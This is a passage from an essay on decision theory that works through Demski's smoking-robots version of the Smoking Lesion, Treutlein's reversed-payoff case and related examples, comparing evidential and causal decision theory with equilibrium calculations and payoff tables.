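The classic Smoking Lesion gives its agents fixed statistics about smokers. Here the statistics come from the robots' own behaviour, which depends on what they believe the statistics are. Demski therefore looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that is still each type's best choice once the robots' beliefs reflect it. The idea comes from game theory, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

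He also assumes that the robots explore. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, a robot tries an act at random instead of the one it prefers. A robot that wants to abstain therefore still smokes with probability ε. Exploration serves the same purpose as the trembling hand described earlier.

Suppose there are 100,000 robots of each type, and ε is 1%. If robots smoke only when exploring, there are 1,000 smokers of each type. P(L | smoke) and P(L | abstain) are then both 0.5, so smoking is no evidence for or against L. But an EDT smoke-lover that believes this calculates an expected utility of -40 for smoking and -50 for abstaining, so it decides to smoke, which contradicts the assumption that robots smoke only when exploring.

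Another possibility is that all the smoke-lovers smoke and all the non-smoke-lovers abstain, apart from exploration. There are then 99,000 smoke-lovers and 1,000 non-smoke-lovers among the smokers, so P(L | smoke) is 0.99. The proportions are reversed among the abstainers, so P(L | abstain) is 0.01. A smoke-lover now expects 10 - 99 = -89 from smoking and -1 from abstaining, so it decides to abstain, which makes this pattern unstable too.

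The robots' hidden trait helps determine their choices. If smoke-lovers act on their preference, smoking becomes evidence of that preference, which then gives them a reason to stop. The calibrated version of the classic case did not have this difficulty because the lesion had no effect on how those agents chose.

### The mixed equilibrium

The solution lies between these patterns. The non-smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring, and the smoke-lovers smoke slightly more often, at a rate that makes smoking and not smoking equally valuable to them.

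The rate is easy to find. Say that smoke-lovers smoke with probability kε, where k is a number still to be worked out. With equal numbers of each type, the share of smoke-lovers among smokers is

P(L | smoke) = kε / (kε + ε) = k / (k + 1)

If ε is very small, nearly all the robots abstain, so the abstainers have almost the same makeup as the whole population and P(L | abstain) is about 0.5. The smoke-lovers are indifferent when P(L | smoke) is 0.1 higher than P(L | abstain), or about 0.6. Since P(L | smoke) is k / (k + 1), k is about 1.5.

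Smoke-lovers therefore smoke at a rate of 1.5ε. In the example, about 1,500 smoke-lovers and 1,000 non-smoke-lovers smoke, so 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers. (The exact number of smoke-lovers is nearer 1,492, because ε is 1% rather than vanishingly small.) A smoke-lover gets 10 - 60 = -50 from smoking and about -50 from abstaining. Non-smoke-lovers get -61 from smoking, so they prefer to abstain.

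An indifferent robot has no reason to smoke at any particular rate. Demski suggests that a very small amount of noise in the robots' utility calculations could produce the right rate. Because the two acts are so close in value, the noise would lead a few smoke-lovers to smoke. The rate would also correct itself. If smoke-lovers smoked at 2ε, two-thirds of smokers would be smoke-lovers, smoking would be worth about -56.7 to them, and they would smoke less. If they smoked at 1.2ε, smoking would be worth about -44.5, and more of them would smoke.

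There is no other equilibrium. Any evidence favourable enough to make a non-smoke-lover smoke is more than enough to make a smoke-lover smoke, so smoke-lovers always smoke at least as often as non-smoke-lovers. Smoking is therefore never the favourable evidence that a non-smoke-lover would need, so non-smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring. As the smoke-lovers' rate rises from ε, the gap between P(L | smoke) and P(L | abstain) rises steadily from zero to almost one, so it equals 0.1 at only one rate.

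The result depends on non-smoke-lovers that smoke while exploring, because without them smoking would prove that a robot is a smoke-lover. Smoke-lovers choose to smoke at most half as often as they smoke by accident, so as the exploration rate ε approaches zero, they stop smoking almost entirely.

These robots' probabilities are accurate, since 60% of the smokers are smoke-lovers, so Demski's complaint that the classic problem is ill-posed does not apply. The robots' beliefs are incomplete, however. A decision module that contains U_L always belongs to a smoke-lover, but the robots' design prevents them from using this fact.

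### Other proportions of smoke-lovers

Demski describes the equilibrium only in words. One reader did not find his conclusion obvious and worked out the general case, in which smoke-lovers make up a share n of all robots.

Suppose first that smoking is rare. Then P(L | abstain) is about n, and the share of smoke-lovers among smokers is kn / (kn + 1 - n). For smoke-lovers to be indifferent, this share has to be higher than n by 0.1:

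kn / (kn + 1 - n) = n + 0.1

Solving for k gives

k = 1 + 1 / (9n - 10n²)

With n at 0.5, the second term is 1 / (4.5 - 2.5) = 0.5, and k is 1.5 as before.

This only works if n is below 0.9, since the share of smoke-lovers among smokers cannot exceed 1. When smoke-lovers are more common than that, even the certainty of being one is less than 0.1 worse than the starting probability, and smoke-lovers begin to smoke in large numbers. Let p be the proportion of them that smoke. Practically every smoker is now a smoke-lover, so P(L | smoke) is about 1. Smoke-lovers are indifferent when P(L | abstain) has fallen to 0.9:

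(1 - p)n / (1 - pn) = 0.9

This gives

p = 10 - 9/n

The reader also wrote a quick simulation, which agreed with both formulas. Some values are as follows.

| Share of smoke-lovers | P(L given smoking) | How often smoke-lovers smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.25ε |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.5ε |
| 80% | 0.9 | 2.25ε |
| 95% | about 1 | about 53% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 91% |

The row for 95% can be checked by counting. Of 1,000 robots, 950 are smoke-lovers, and 500 of these smoke. The other 450 abstain, along with the 50 non-smoke-lovers, so 90% of the 500 abstainers are smoke-lovers. Both acts are worth -90 to a smoke-lover.

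Demski's description of smoke-lovers who smoke only slightly more often than they explore is therefore right for equal numbers of smoke-lovers and other robots, but not for every population. A robot that is already almost sure it is a smoke-lover gets little further bad news from smoking, so it is more willing to smoke.

### Who ends up better off?

The comparison below covers two populations of robots, one that follows CDT and one that follows EDT. Each has equal numbers of the two types, and we assume ε is small enough to ignore.

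| | CDT robots | EDT robots |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lovers that smoke | all | almost none |
| Smoke-lovers that the hunter destroys | all | all |
| Typical smoke-lover's P(L) after acting | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Smoke-lovers' average utility | -90 | about -100 |
| Non-smoke-lovers' average utility | 0 | 0 |

The hunter destroys the same number of robots in both populations. EDT smoke-lovers give up 10 units of utility by abstaining, and all they gain is remaining unsure whether they are smoke-lovers. A CDT smoke-lover that has just smoked can infer that the hunter is coming, which is bad news but was equally true before it smoked. Demski concludes that EDT seems to be making a mistake and adds that choosing a policy in advance would not correct it.

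Followers of CDT can now ask followers of EDT "why ain'cha rich?". The EDT robots can't give the causal decision theorists' reply, that the richer group had better opportunities, because the hunter's list depends only on a robot's type, not on its decision theory or on how it is going to act. Smoke-lovers in both populations face the same fate and have the same two options, but those that follow CDT do better. The comparison doesn't require a common scale for the two types, because it only compares robots of the same type.

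Among smoke-lovers, those who smoke get -90 and those who abstain get -100. A defender of EDT might point out that abstainers still do better than smokers on average, even in the EDT population, but this is only because more of the smokers have the fatal trait, as in the classic case. Of every ten smokers, six are smoke-lovers who get -90 and four are non-smoke-lovers who get -1, for an average of -54.4 if the two scales can be combined. The abstainers average about -50.

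A more serious reply is that the robots in both populations are badly designed, and that a well-designed EDT robot would know what it liked and would smoke. This is correct, but the CDT robots have the same defect and it does not harm them in this case.

The loss can also be large. If smoking were worth 40 to a smoke-lover instead of 10, with equal numbers of each type, k would rise to 9, but smoke-lovers would still smoke very rarely, and each would lose almost 40. The loss is greatest, at about 50 for each smoke-lover, when smoking is worth half as much as survival. If smoking were worth 60, a third of smoke-lovers would smoke, and the average loss would fall back to 40. EDT smoke-lovers would all smoke, as CDT smoke-lovers do, only if they valued smoking at least as much as survival.

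## Can the same ignorance be turned against causal decision theory?

In the smoking-robots case, a CDT smoke-lover does well without knowing its type, because smoking is worth 10 more to it whether or not the hunter is coming. In the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein kept the robots and the hunter but changed the payoffs so that a smoke-lover does need to know its type. EDT robots seem to do better in his version.

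### The reversed-payoff case

Treutlein's robots don't care whether they survive. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, which is worth 10, but the robot then gets terribly sick, which is worth -100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy, and 10 - 100 = -90 to one that survives. A non-smoke-lover loses 100 by smoking in either case. The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover and no other robot, and the robots know everything except their own type.

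| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | -90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | -100 | -100 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

Every smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking, since the hunter destroys them all. No one ever incurs the -90, but a smoke-lover's decision module still has to give it some weight, as in Demski's case.

Suppose again that half of the robots are smoke-lovers. A CDT smoke-lover gets:

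EU_CDT(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-90) = -40

EU_CDT(abstain) = 0

It abstains, as do the non-smoke-lovers, so every CDT robot ends up with 0.

For an EDT smoke-lover, abstaining is also worth 0, and the value of smoking depends on what smoking reveals:

EU_EDT(smoke) = 10 × P(L | smoke) - 90 × (1 - P(L | smoke)) = 100 × P(L | smoke) - 90

Treutlein argues that P(L | smoke) is about 1, because a non-smoke-lover loses 100 by smoking whatever the hunter does and so has no reason to smoke, no matter what it believes. A robot that finds itself smoking can infer that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter is coming. Smoking is then worth about 10, so the EDT smoke-lover smokes.

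If this is right, followers of EDT can ask "why ain'cha rich?" just as followers of CDT could in Demski's case, since EDT smoke-lovers get about 10 and CDT smoke-lovers get 0.

### Can CDT avoid the problem if smoke-lovers are common?

If a share n of robots are smoke-lovers, a CDT smoke-lover assigns smoking an expected utility of 10n - 90(1 - n) = 100n - 90. It therefore smokes if more than 90% of robots are smoke-lovers, and in that case the example is no objection to CDT. Treutlein suspected that with other payoffs a CDT robot would still choose wrongly, as long as it was not certain from the start that it was a smoke-lover.

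He was right, and the proof is short. Let c be the loss to a smoke-lover from smoking and surviving, which was 90 above. Then

EU_CDT(smoke) = 10n - c(1 - n)

This is below zero, so that the robot abstains, whenever

c > 10n / (1 - n)

The right-hand side is a finite number for every n below 1, so there is always a loss large enough to exceed it.

| Share of smoke-lovers | CDT smoke-lovers abstain if the loss is above |
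|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 |

No smoke-lover can suffer the loss, so making it larger won't change what would happen to any smoke-lover that smoked, yet it changes what CDT smoke-lovers do. Even so, a robot that sees a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining 10 has an ordinary reason to be careful.

### Would EDT robots really smoke?

Treutlein does not work out how often his robots would smoke. The check below, which is not part of his argument, combines his payoffs with Demski's assumption that robots explore.

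Suppose there are 100,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1%. If smoke-lovers choose to smoke and the others choose to abstain, the smokers are 99,000 smoke-lovers and 1,000 non-smoke-lovers, so P(L | smoke) is 0.99. Smoking is then worth 99 - 90 = 9 to a smoke-lover, so the smoke-lovers keep smoking. This is the equilibrium Treutlein has in mind.

But suppose that robots smoke only when exploring. There are then 1,000 smokers of each type, P(L | smoke) is 0.5, and smoking is worth -40 to a smoke-lover. All the robots keep abstaining, so this is an equilibrium too, and the EDT robots do no better in it than CDT robots.

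Which of the two patterns occurs depends on how much more often smoke-lovers smoke. If there are equal numbers of each type and smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as non-smoke-lovers, P(L | smoke) is k / (k + 1). Smoking is worth more than 0 only if this is above 0.9, so k must be above 9. If smoke-lovers are a share n of the robots, k must be above 9(1 - n)/n. For example, if one robot in ten is a smoke-lover, smoke-lovers must smoke more than 81 times as often as the others.

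At exactly k = 9, a smoke-lover is indifferent between smoking and not smoking, but this balance is unstable. If a few more smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would become better evidence of being a smoke-lover, which would make it more attractive and lead still more of them to smoke. If a few stopped, the rest would stop too. With Demski's original payoffs, by contrast, a small change in the smoking rate would reverse itself.

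Treutlein's premise that only a smoke-lover could have a reason to smoke is still true, but exploring robots smoke without a reason. The premise therefore implies that every robot that chooses to smoke is a smoke-lover, but not that nearly every robot that smokes is one. A robot that could tell its choices from its explorations might condition on "I chose to smoke" instead of "I smoke". But in a population where nobody chooses to smoke, that event has probability zero, so the EDT formula gives no answer. The robot would have to work out from the payoffs which robots could choose to smoke. Demski's robots lack introspection, so they probably can't tell choices from explorations anyway.

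The result also depends on why robots smoke by accident. Suppose the accidents come from small errors in their utility calculations rather than from exploring at a fixed rate. In the abstaining pattern, smoking looks 40 worse than abstaining to a smoke-lover and 100 worse to a non-smoke-lover. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, about 2.3% of smoke-lovers would smoke by mistake, but fewer than one in a million of the others would. Nearly all smokers would then be smoke-lovers, so smoking would become attractive to them and the abstaining pattern would break down. Treutlein's conclusion therefore holds if robots rarely make mistakes that look much worse than the alternative, but not if they explore at a fixed rate.

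Exploration also limits how large the loss can be. If P(L | smoke) is 0.99, EDT smoke-lovers would abstain when the loss from smoking and surviving is above 990, for the same reason that CDT robots abstain when n is 0.99. But EDT robots can reach this confidence when only half of them are smoke-lovers.

### The magic-sword reply

Another reader of Demski's post replied that CDT gives the right advice in Treutlein's case and that the smoke-lover should abstain. To make this more intuitive, the reader retold the problem as a different story.

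In a certain kingdom, some people are good and others are evil, and they don't necessarily know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds but afflicts an evil person with extreme itchiness for life. In the reader's table, someone who is in fact good values taking the sword at 10 supposing they are good and at -90 supposing they are evil. Leaving it alone is worth 0, so the payoffs are the same as the smoke-lover's.

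An evil person does not care about heroic deeds, so they value taking the sword at 0 if it treats them as good and -100 if it treats them as evil, and they never gain by taking it. The reader thinks Treutlein's table should also have had a 0 for the non-smoke-lover that smokes and is then destroyed.

Suppose someone is good without knowing it and believes that most people are evil. On the information they have, they are probably evil too, and taking the sword would probably make them itch for life. The reader says that they should leave it alone, but should take it if most people are good (with these payoffs, more than nine in ten would have to be). CDT recommends the same.

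The reader admits that a real person might do better by imagining wielding the sword without harm, noticing a warm feeling, and reasoning that an evil person would not have felt it. The reader calls this "side-channel information", meaning evidence that arrives by a route the problem doesn't mention. The feeling is a by-product of calculating utility, and Treutlein's robots can't feel it. The reader thinks the case for leaving the sword alone would be very strong in a society where people were so bad at introspection that they could learn about their values only by watching what they did, and where they had never faced an earlier choice that separated good people from evil ones.

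This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a smoke-lover should smoke simply because it likes smoking, but it does not answer Treutlein's argument, which does not depend on a warm feeling. His robots treat the act itself as evidence, and Demski's design allows robots to learn from their acts. In the kingdom, the corresponding argument is that only a good person would choose to take the sword, so anyone who chooses to take it is safe.

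### What makes a choice right?

The reader and Treutlein partly disagree about how to judge a choice. If we judge it by the agent's true type, every smoke-lover should smoke, because smoking would gain it 10. But we often judge choices by what the agent could know. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 10 for heads and loses 90 for tails. Someone who declines the bet has chosen well, even if the coin would have landed heads.

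In Demski's original case, a smoke-lover should smoke whether we judge the choice by the robot's true type or by its evidence, so we don't need to decide which standard is right. In Treutlein's case, the two standards may lead to different choices. His objection to CDT is in this respect weaker than Demski's objection to EDT.

The comparison with a coin is somewhat unfair to EDT, though. People who regularly accept the coin bet lose 40 on average. When EDT robots are in the smoking equilibrium, only the smoke-lovers take the gamble, and they win, so robots lose only when they explore. The robots' decision modules separate the two types correctly although their epistemic modules can't, because only a module that contains U_L ranks smoking above abstaining. A robot that knows how other robots behave also knows that those who choose to smoke do well, and this should arguably count as part of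 what the robot can know.

A defender of CDT can answer that this knowledge is available only in a population that already smokes. CDT robots smoke only by accident, and half of those that do are non-smoke-lovers, so the robots' belief that smoking is a bad bet is accurate. Followers of EDT and CDT would still disagree about whether an agent may use, before it acts, the evidence its act would provide. They already disagreed about this in the classic Smoking Lesion, so the sword story can't settle it.

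### Can verdicts about cases justify a theory?

So far the argument has relied heavily on verdicts, such as that the smoke-lover should smoke or that the good person should leave the sword alone. DiGiovanni (2026) objects to this way of arguing in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, because to say that an agent should choose A is only to claim that it has decisive reasons for A. A strong feeling that it should choose A is therefore not another reason for A, and only the reasons themselves can justify choosing it.

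DiGiovanni gives the example of a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The friend can't work out the odds but feels strongly that playing is right, and so assigns a high probability to winning. A theorist makes a similar mistake by deciding what to do in a list of problems and then looking for a rule that gives those answers. DiGiovanni cites Demski's remark that CDT solves his robot case correctly, and a different problem of Treutlein's, as examples of this habit.

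On this view, intuitions about cases still help us find possible reasons, which we can then judge on their merits. One objection is that a strong intuition might reflect good reasons that nobody can yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that such an intuition would be weak evidence, since people get very little feedback on whether intuitions of this kind are right. Many philosophers would resist the argument, because they let verdicts about cases and general principles support each other and revise both until they fit.

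The criticism applies only partly to the robot cases, since both Demski and Treutlein give reasons for their verdicts. DiGiovanni gives an example of a reason that seems to need no further support: an agent should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences. This applies to the smoke-lover in Demski's case, if we measure the consequences by the utility function in its decision module, but not to the robot in Treutlein's case, which isn't certain whether smoking would cause better or worse consequences. Defending smoking there requires a different reason, such as that an agent should use everything its choice would reveal about itself.

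The usual complaint against EDT is that an agent should not give anything up for good news. DiGiovanni traces the intuition in favour of smoking in the Smoking Lesion to this complaint. It applies to EDT smoke-lovers in Demski's case, who give up 10 to avoid a bad sign. It has less force in Treutlein's case, because the 10 a smoke-lover gains there is a real effect of smoking. Smoking also brings the news that the hunter is coming, but the robot doesn't give anything up to receive it.

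### The absent-minded football fan

Demski has written that Treutlein's comment, along with other considerations, had brought him close to giving up on CDT. He later gave his own example in which CDT seems to go wrong in the same way.

An absent-minded football fan always forgets which team they support. They would love a mug with their own team's colours and hate one with another team's. They know that their impulse purchases are almost always for the right team. They are looking at mugs for several teams and deciding whether to buy one.

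Suppose that there are four teams, each equally likely to be the favourite. The right mug is worth 10, a wrong one is worth -10, and buying nothing is worth 0. Past experience shows that 95% of the fan's purchases are for the right team. For any particular mug:

EU_CDT(buy) = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (-10) = -5

EU_EDT(buy) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (-10) = 9

CDT treats the favourite team as a hidden cause of the choice. Buying the red mug can't make the red team the favourite, so the probability that red is the favourite stays at one in four, and the fan doesn't buy a mug. EDT recommends buying because a mug the fan buys is usually the right one.

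The example raises the same worry as the classic Smoking Lesion. If the fan follows a decision theory and doesn't know the favourite team, it is unclear why they would usually pick that team's mug. Demski answers this by adding a tiny bonus to the calculated value of anything connected with the favourite team. For an EDT fan all four mugs are worth 9, so the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the right one, and the fan's purchases match the statistics.

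For a CDT fan, the four mugs tie at -5, and the bonus is much too small to make any of them better than buying nothing. But suppose the shop gives every visitor a mug and asks only which one they want. The bonus would then lead the CDT fan to choose the right mug and gain 10. The option to leave without a mug makes the fan worse off, because they take it instead of choosing the right mug.

Like Treutlein's robots, EDT fans are not guaranteed to do well. If they bought mugs only at random, a quarter of their purchases would be right, EDT would also value a mug at -5, and they would never discover how reliable their impulses were. The example assumes fans already have a record of good impulse purchases.

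The fan is easier to imagine than a robot that can't inspect its own utility function, but real fans would probably notice the impulse to reach for a particular mug. If that impulse is right 95% of the time, a CDT fan who notices it can use 0.95 as the starting probability, and CDT then also values the mug at 9. The case is a problem for CDT only if the fan can't observe the impulse before acting on it.

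### Egan's Psychopath Button

Earlier arguments against CDT also used acts that reveal something about the agent. Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (drafted in 2005 and published in 2007), which contains Murder Lesion, also describes Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan reports that some people are unsure about Murder Lesion, but that nearly everyone agrees that Paul should not press.

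Schwarz's payoffs for the case, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, happen to match the smoke-lover's in Treutlein's table. Pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and -90 if he is, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, but that 95% of people who press are psychopaths. CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (-90) = 5 and recommends it. EDT values it at 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (-90) = -85 and recommends doing nothing.

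| | Reversed-payoff case | Psychopath Button |
|---|---|---|
| The act is worth 10 if the agent | is a smoke-lover | is not a psychopath |
| The act is worth -90 if the agent | is not a smoke-lover | is a psychopath |
| Choosing the act suggests that the agent | is a smoke-lover | is a psychopath |
| CDT recommends the act if | P(smoke-lover) is above 0.9 | P(psychopath) is below 0.1 |
| CDT's advice at the stated probabilities | Abstain | Press |
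| EDT's advice | Smoke | Do nothing |

In both cases a hidden fact about the agent determines whether the act does good or harm, and CDT does not count the act as evidence about that fact. As a result, a CDT agent presses too readily in the Psychopath Button, where pressing is a sign that pressing will end badly, and is too reluctant to smoke in Treutlein's case, where smoking is a sign that smoking will go well.

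*Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a forum post on Egan's paper, describes a general method for building such cases, which is to change the hidden cause in the Smoking Lesion, here a gene, so that it makes smoking dangerous instead of causing cancer by itself. Suppose that smoking is worth 10, cancer costs 100, 5% of people have the gene, and every carrier who smokes gets cancer. CDT values smoking at 10 - 5 = 5 and recommends it. If 90% of smokers are carriers, EDT values smoking at 10 - 90 = -80. According to the post, the gene has to be rare, because CDT would also advise against smoking if the gene were common.

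Treutlein's case avoids an objection to the Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion, which is that followers of CDT could not have the beliefs these cases give them. If everyone in Paul's position followed CDT, they would all press, and only 5% of them would be psychopaths. Schwarz makes a related point about a single agent. If pressing is rational and Paul knows that he is rational, he knows he will press, so he can't remain confident that he isn't a psychopath. In Treutlein's case, CDT robots all abstain, and they are right to believe that half of them are smoke-lovers.

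Philosophers have defended CDT against the Psychopath Button. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) denies that such cases refute the theory. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT, because they can refute it only if familiar problems like Newcomb's already do. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, shows that when an agent's choice undermines itself and a safe option is available, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Solomon's defence would not help with Treutlein's case, where CDT already recommends the safe option and risk aversion would only reinforce that recommendation.

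Schwarz's own defence is that Paul's beliefs should change as he deliberates. The more inclined he is to press, the more confident he should be that he is a psychopath, and the less attractive pressing becomes. If he decides against pressing, he becomes confident that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks good again. The only stable state is to be 10% inclined to press and 90% inclined to do nothing. Paul then thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-90) = 0, the same as doing nothing.

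Arif Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend pressing the button. Suppose Paul had another button that also kills all psychopaths, but people who aren't psychopaths would press it too, and pressing it lowers his payoff by 1. Everyone agrees that pressing this button is better than doing nothing. If Paul had to choose between the two buttons, CDT would favour the original, since it is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath. Ahmed concludes that CDT must also rank the original button above doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the original button depends on the other options. When Paul has to press one of the two, he should expect to press the original and believe that he is a psychopath, so he values pressing it at -90. When he can do nothing instead, he should be undecided, and he values pressing it at 0.

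This defence works only if the agent's beliefs respond to its own deliberation. Schwarz allows that we can perhaps imagine an agent that learns what it will do only by observing its own behaviour, but he says real agents are not like that and ideally rational ones plausibly aren't either. Demski's robots are agents of this kind. A CDT smoke-lover's beliefs don't change as its decision module moves towards or away from smoking, so in Treutlein's case it still starts from a probability of 0.5, calculates -40 and abstains.

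## Is the fault missing information or an inconsistent expected-utility sum?

Because they don't know their type, EDT smoke-lovers get almost 10 less utility in the smoking-robots case, and CDT smoke-lovers get 10 less in the reversed-payoff case. Demski, writing only about the smoking-robots case, thinks the problem is that the robots' beliefs leave out a fact that helps determine their choices. Treutlein thinks the problem is how the robots combine their beliefs with their utilities.

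### Demski's diagnosis

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski says that he probably got the idea from an academic paper on CDT that he could not find again. Applied to the robots, it runs as follows:

1. A robot's utility function is one of the causes of its act.
2. An EDT robot cannot condition on its utility function, because its epistemic module has no access to it.
3. If it could, its act would give it no further evidence about its type, or about whether the hunter is coming.
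4. EDT therefore goes wrong by treating the act as evidence for something that the missing knowledge would have screened off.
5. CDT corrects the error by cutting the link that this knowledge would have screened off.

On this view, CDT corrects for agents' inability to observe all the causes of their choices. Ideal agents would not need it, because EDT would recommend the same actions.

Philosophers have long made a similar argument about people. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes a naive EDT, which uses correlations uncritically, from a sophisticated one. His example is a Smoking Lesion with a gene in place of the lesion. Sophisticated EDT conditions on the gene, or on a tickle that reveals it. Vassend says this imitates CDT by holding fixed whatever else could explain the correlation between an act and an outcome. He also argues that the method fails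 in some different cases, where the best act will not influence the outcome the agent wants.

Demski knew that CDT seems to do badly in Newcomb's problem, which is a difficulty for the claim that CDT corrects EDT's errors. He suggested that the usual causal diagram of the problem might be wrong, and that with the right one CDT might always do at least as well as EDT.

### Treutlein's diagnosis

Treutlein doubts that missing information is a fault in itself. An EDT robot's choice does not take into account facts it cannot condition on, but any agent that does not know everything has the same limitation. The CDT smoke-lover in the smoking-robots case lacks the same information and still makes the right choice. Treutlein also points out that a mistaken causal diagram does not seem to explain CDT's failure in his own case, because the CDT robots correctly believe that smoking has no effect on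 their type.

He finds the fault in the expected-utility sum. Let N again be the fact of being a non-smoke-lover. An EDT smoke-lover calculates:

EU_EDT(smoke) = P(L | smoke) × U_L(smoke, L) + P(N | smoke) × U_L(smoke, N)

The second product multiplies the probability that the robot is a non-smoke-lover by a smoke-lover's utility for the result. But a non-smoke-lover would have U_N, not U_L. Treutlein objects that the probability assumes the robot doesn't know its type, while the utility assumes it does.

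The mismatch also makes the robots' acts informative. Each type ranks the acts by its own utility function, so a robot's act carries information about a utility function that is missing from its beliefs. Treutlein calls this information "back-handed".

His corrected sum is the formula given earlier for robots that average over possible preferences. It weights each type's own expected utility by the probability of being that type.

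Treutlein explains the two expected utilities as the expected values of U_L and U_N given the act, but they have to be conditional on the robot's type as well. Otherwise the sum would still apply U_L to the possibility that the robot is a non-smoke-lover, which would bring the mismatch back. With equal numbers of each type, the expected utility of smoking in the reversed-payoff case would then be 0.5 × (-40) + 0.5 × (-100) = -70 instead of the correct -45. The difference is easy to miss because both versions give -45.5 in the smoking-robots case.

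### What happens if we repair the robots?

Demski's diagnosis suggests a repair that adds the robot's type to its beliefs, while Treutlein's suggests one that averages utility over the types. The calculations below apply both repairs to both cases, which neither author does, and again assume equal numbers of each type.

Suppose first that each robot knows its type. A smoke-lover gives L a probability of 1, and learning which act it performs cannot change that. It smokes in both cases, because smoking gives it -90 rather than -100 in the smoking-robots case and 10 rather than 0 in the reversed-payoff case. A non-smoke-lover gives L a probability of 0 and abstains in both cases, because smoking would lower its utility by 1 in the first and by 100 in the second. These results are the same for EDT and CDT, and they do not depend on how common smoke-lovers are.

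If the robots average over types instead, every robot smokes in the smoking-robots case, as we saw earlier. In the reversed-payoff case:

EU(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-100) = -45

EU(abstain) = 0

Every robot abstains. More generally, if a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth 110n - 100 in this case. EDT and CDT again agree with each other: all the robots smoke if n is greater than 10/11, and otherwise none do.

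| | Robots that know their type | Robots that average over types |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking-robots case: smoke-lover | Smokes, gets -90 | Smokes, gets -90 |
| Smoking-robots case: non-smoke-lover | Abstains, gets 0 | Smokes, gets -1 |
| Reversed-payoff case: smoke-lover | Smokes, gets 10 | Abstains, gets 0 |
| Reversed-payoff case: non-smoke-lover | Abstains, gets 0 | Abstains, gets 0 |

Both repairs end the disagreement between EDT and CDT, but only knowledge of its type leads every robot to the act that is best for it. Robots that average no longer act according to their type. In the smoking-robots case, the non-smoke-lovers lose utility on something they do not want, and in the reversed-payoff case, the smoke-lovers miss a guaranteed benefit.

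The common scale that averaging needs is a further difficulty. An agent's preferences do not provide one, since the unit of utility is arbitrary.

Multiplying every number in U_N by 100 doesn't change the non-smoke-lovers' preferences, but in the smoking-robots case it makes the averaged value of smoking 0.5 × (-90) + 0.5 × (-100) = -95, compared with -50 for abstaining. All the robots now abstain, whereas before they all smoked. If we instead divide U_N by 100 in the reversed-payoff case, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-1) = 4.5, and all the robots smoke.

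In the smoking-robots case, both types value destruction at -100, which could be used to set a common scale. The shared figure is only a convention, though, unless there is independent reason to think both types mind destruction equally. The original robots do not need a common scale, since each uses only one utility function.

### CDT's sum has the same mismatch

Treutlein describes the inconsistency as a problem in the calculations of EDT robots, but CDT robots have it too. A CDT smoke-lover calculates:

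EU_CDT(smoke) = P(L) × U_L(smoke, L) + P(N) × U_L(smoke, N)

This sum differs from the evidential sum only because its probabilities are not conditional on smoking. The second product still multiplies the probability of being a non-smoke-lover by a smoke-lover's utility. In the reversed-payoff case, that product is 0.5 × (-90), but a non-smoke-lover that smoked would lose 100. In the smoking-robots case, it is 0.5 × 10, where 10 is the utility of a smoke-lover that smokes and survives, but no smoke-lover survives.

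The mismatch is present in both cases, but CDT goes wrong in only one, so the mismatch alone is not enough to make a choice wrong. The difference comes from the payoffs. The table below shows how much a smoke-lover gains by smoking, measured by U_L.

| | If it is a smoke-lover | If it is a non-smoke-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking-robots case | 10 | 10 |
| Reversed-payoff case | 10 | -90 |

A CDT smoke-lover averages the two figures in each row, with weights n and 1 - n. In the smoking-robots case the average is always 10, so including a state that is impossible for a smoke-lover does no harm. In the reversed-payoff case the average is -40 when there are equal numbers of each type, and the impossible state determines the smoke-lover's choice.

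Averaging over types would remove the mismatch, but it would not help a smoke-lover in the reversed-payoff case. It would lower the value of smoking from -40 to -45, and the robot would still abstain. The two calculations lead a smoke-lover to different choices only if between 90% and about 90.9% of robots are smoke-lovers. CDT therefore fails in this case because of the weight it gives to being a non-smoke-lover, and hardly at all because of which utility function it applies to that possibility.

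### Why CDT does not copy an informed agent

Demski correctly concludes that CDT cuts the link that knowledge would have screened off, but a robot that knows its type also differs from an uninformed one in another way. The table below gives the probability of being a smoke-lover that different smoke-lovers use for each act in the smoking-robots case.

| | For smoking | For abstaining |
|---|---|---|
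| EDT, type unknown (at equilibrium) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| CDT, type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EDT or CDT, type known | 1 | 1 |

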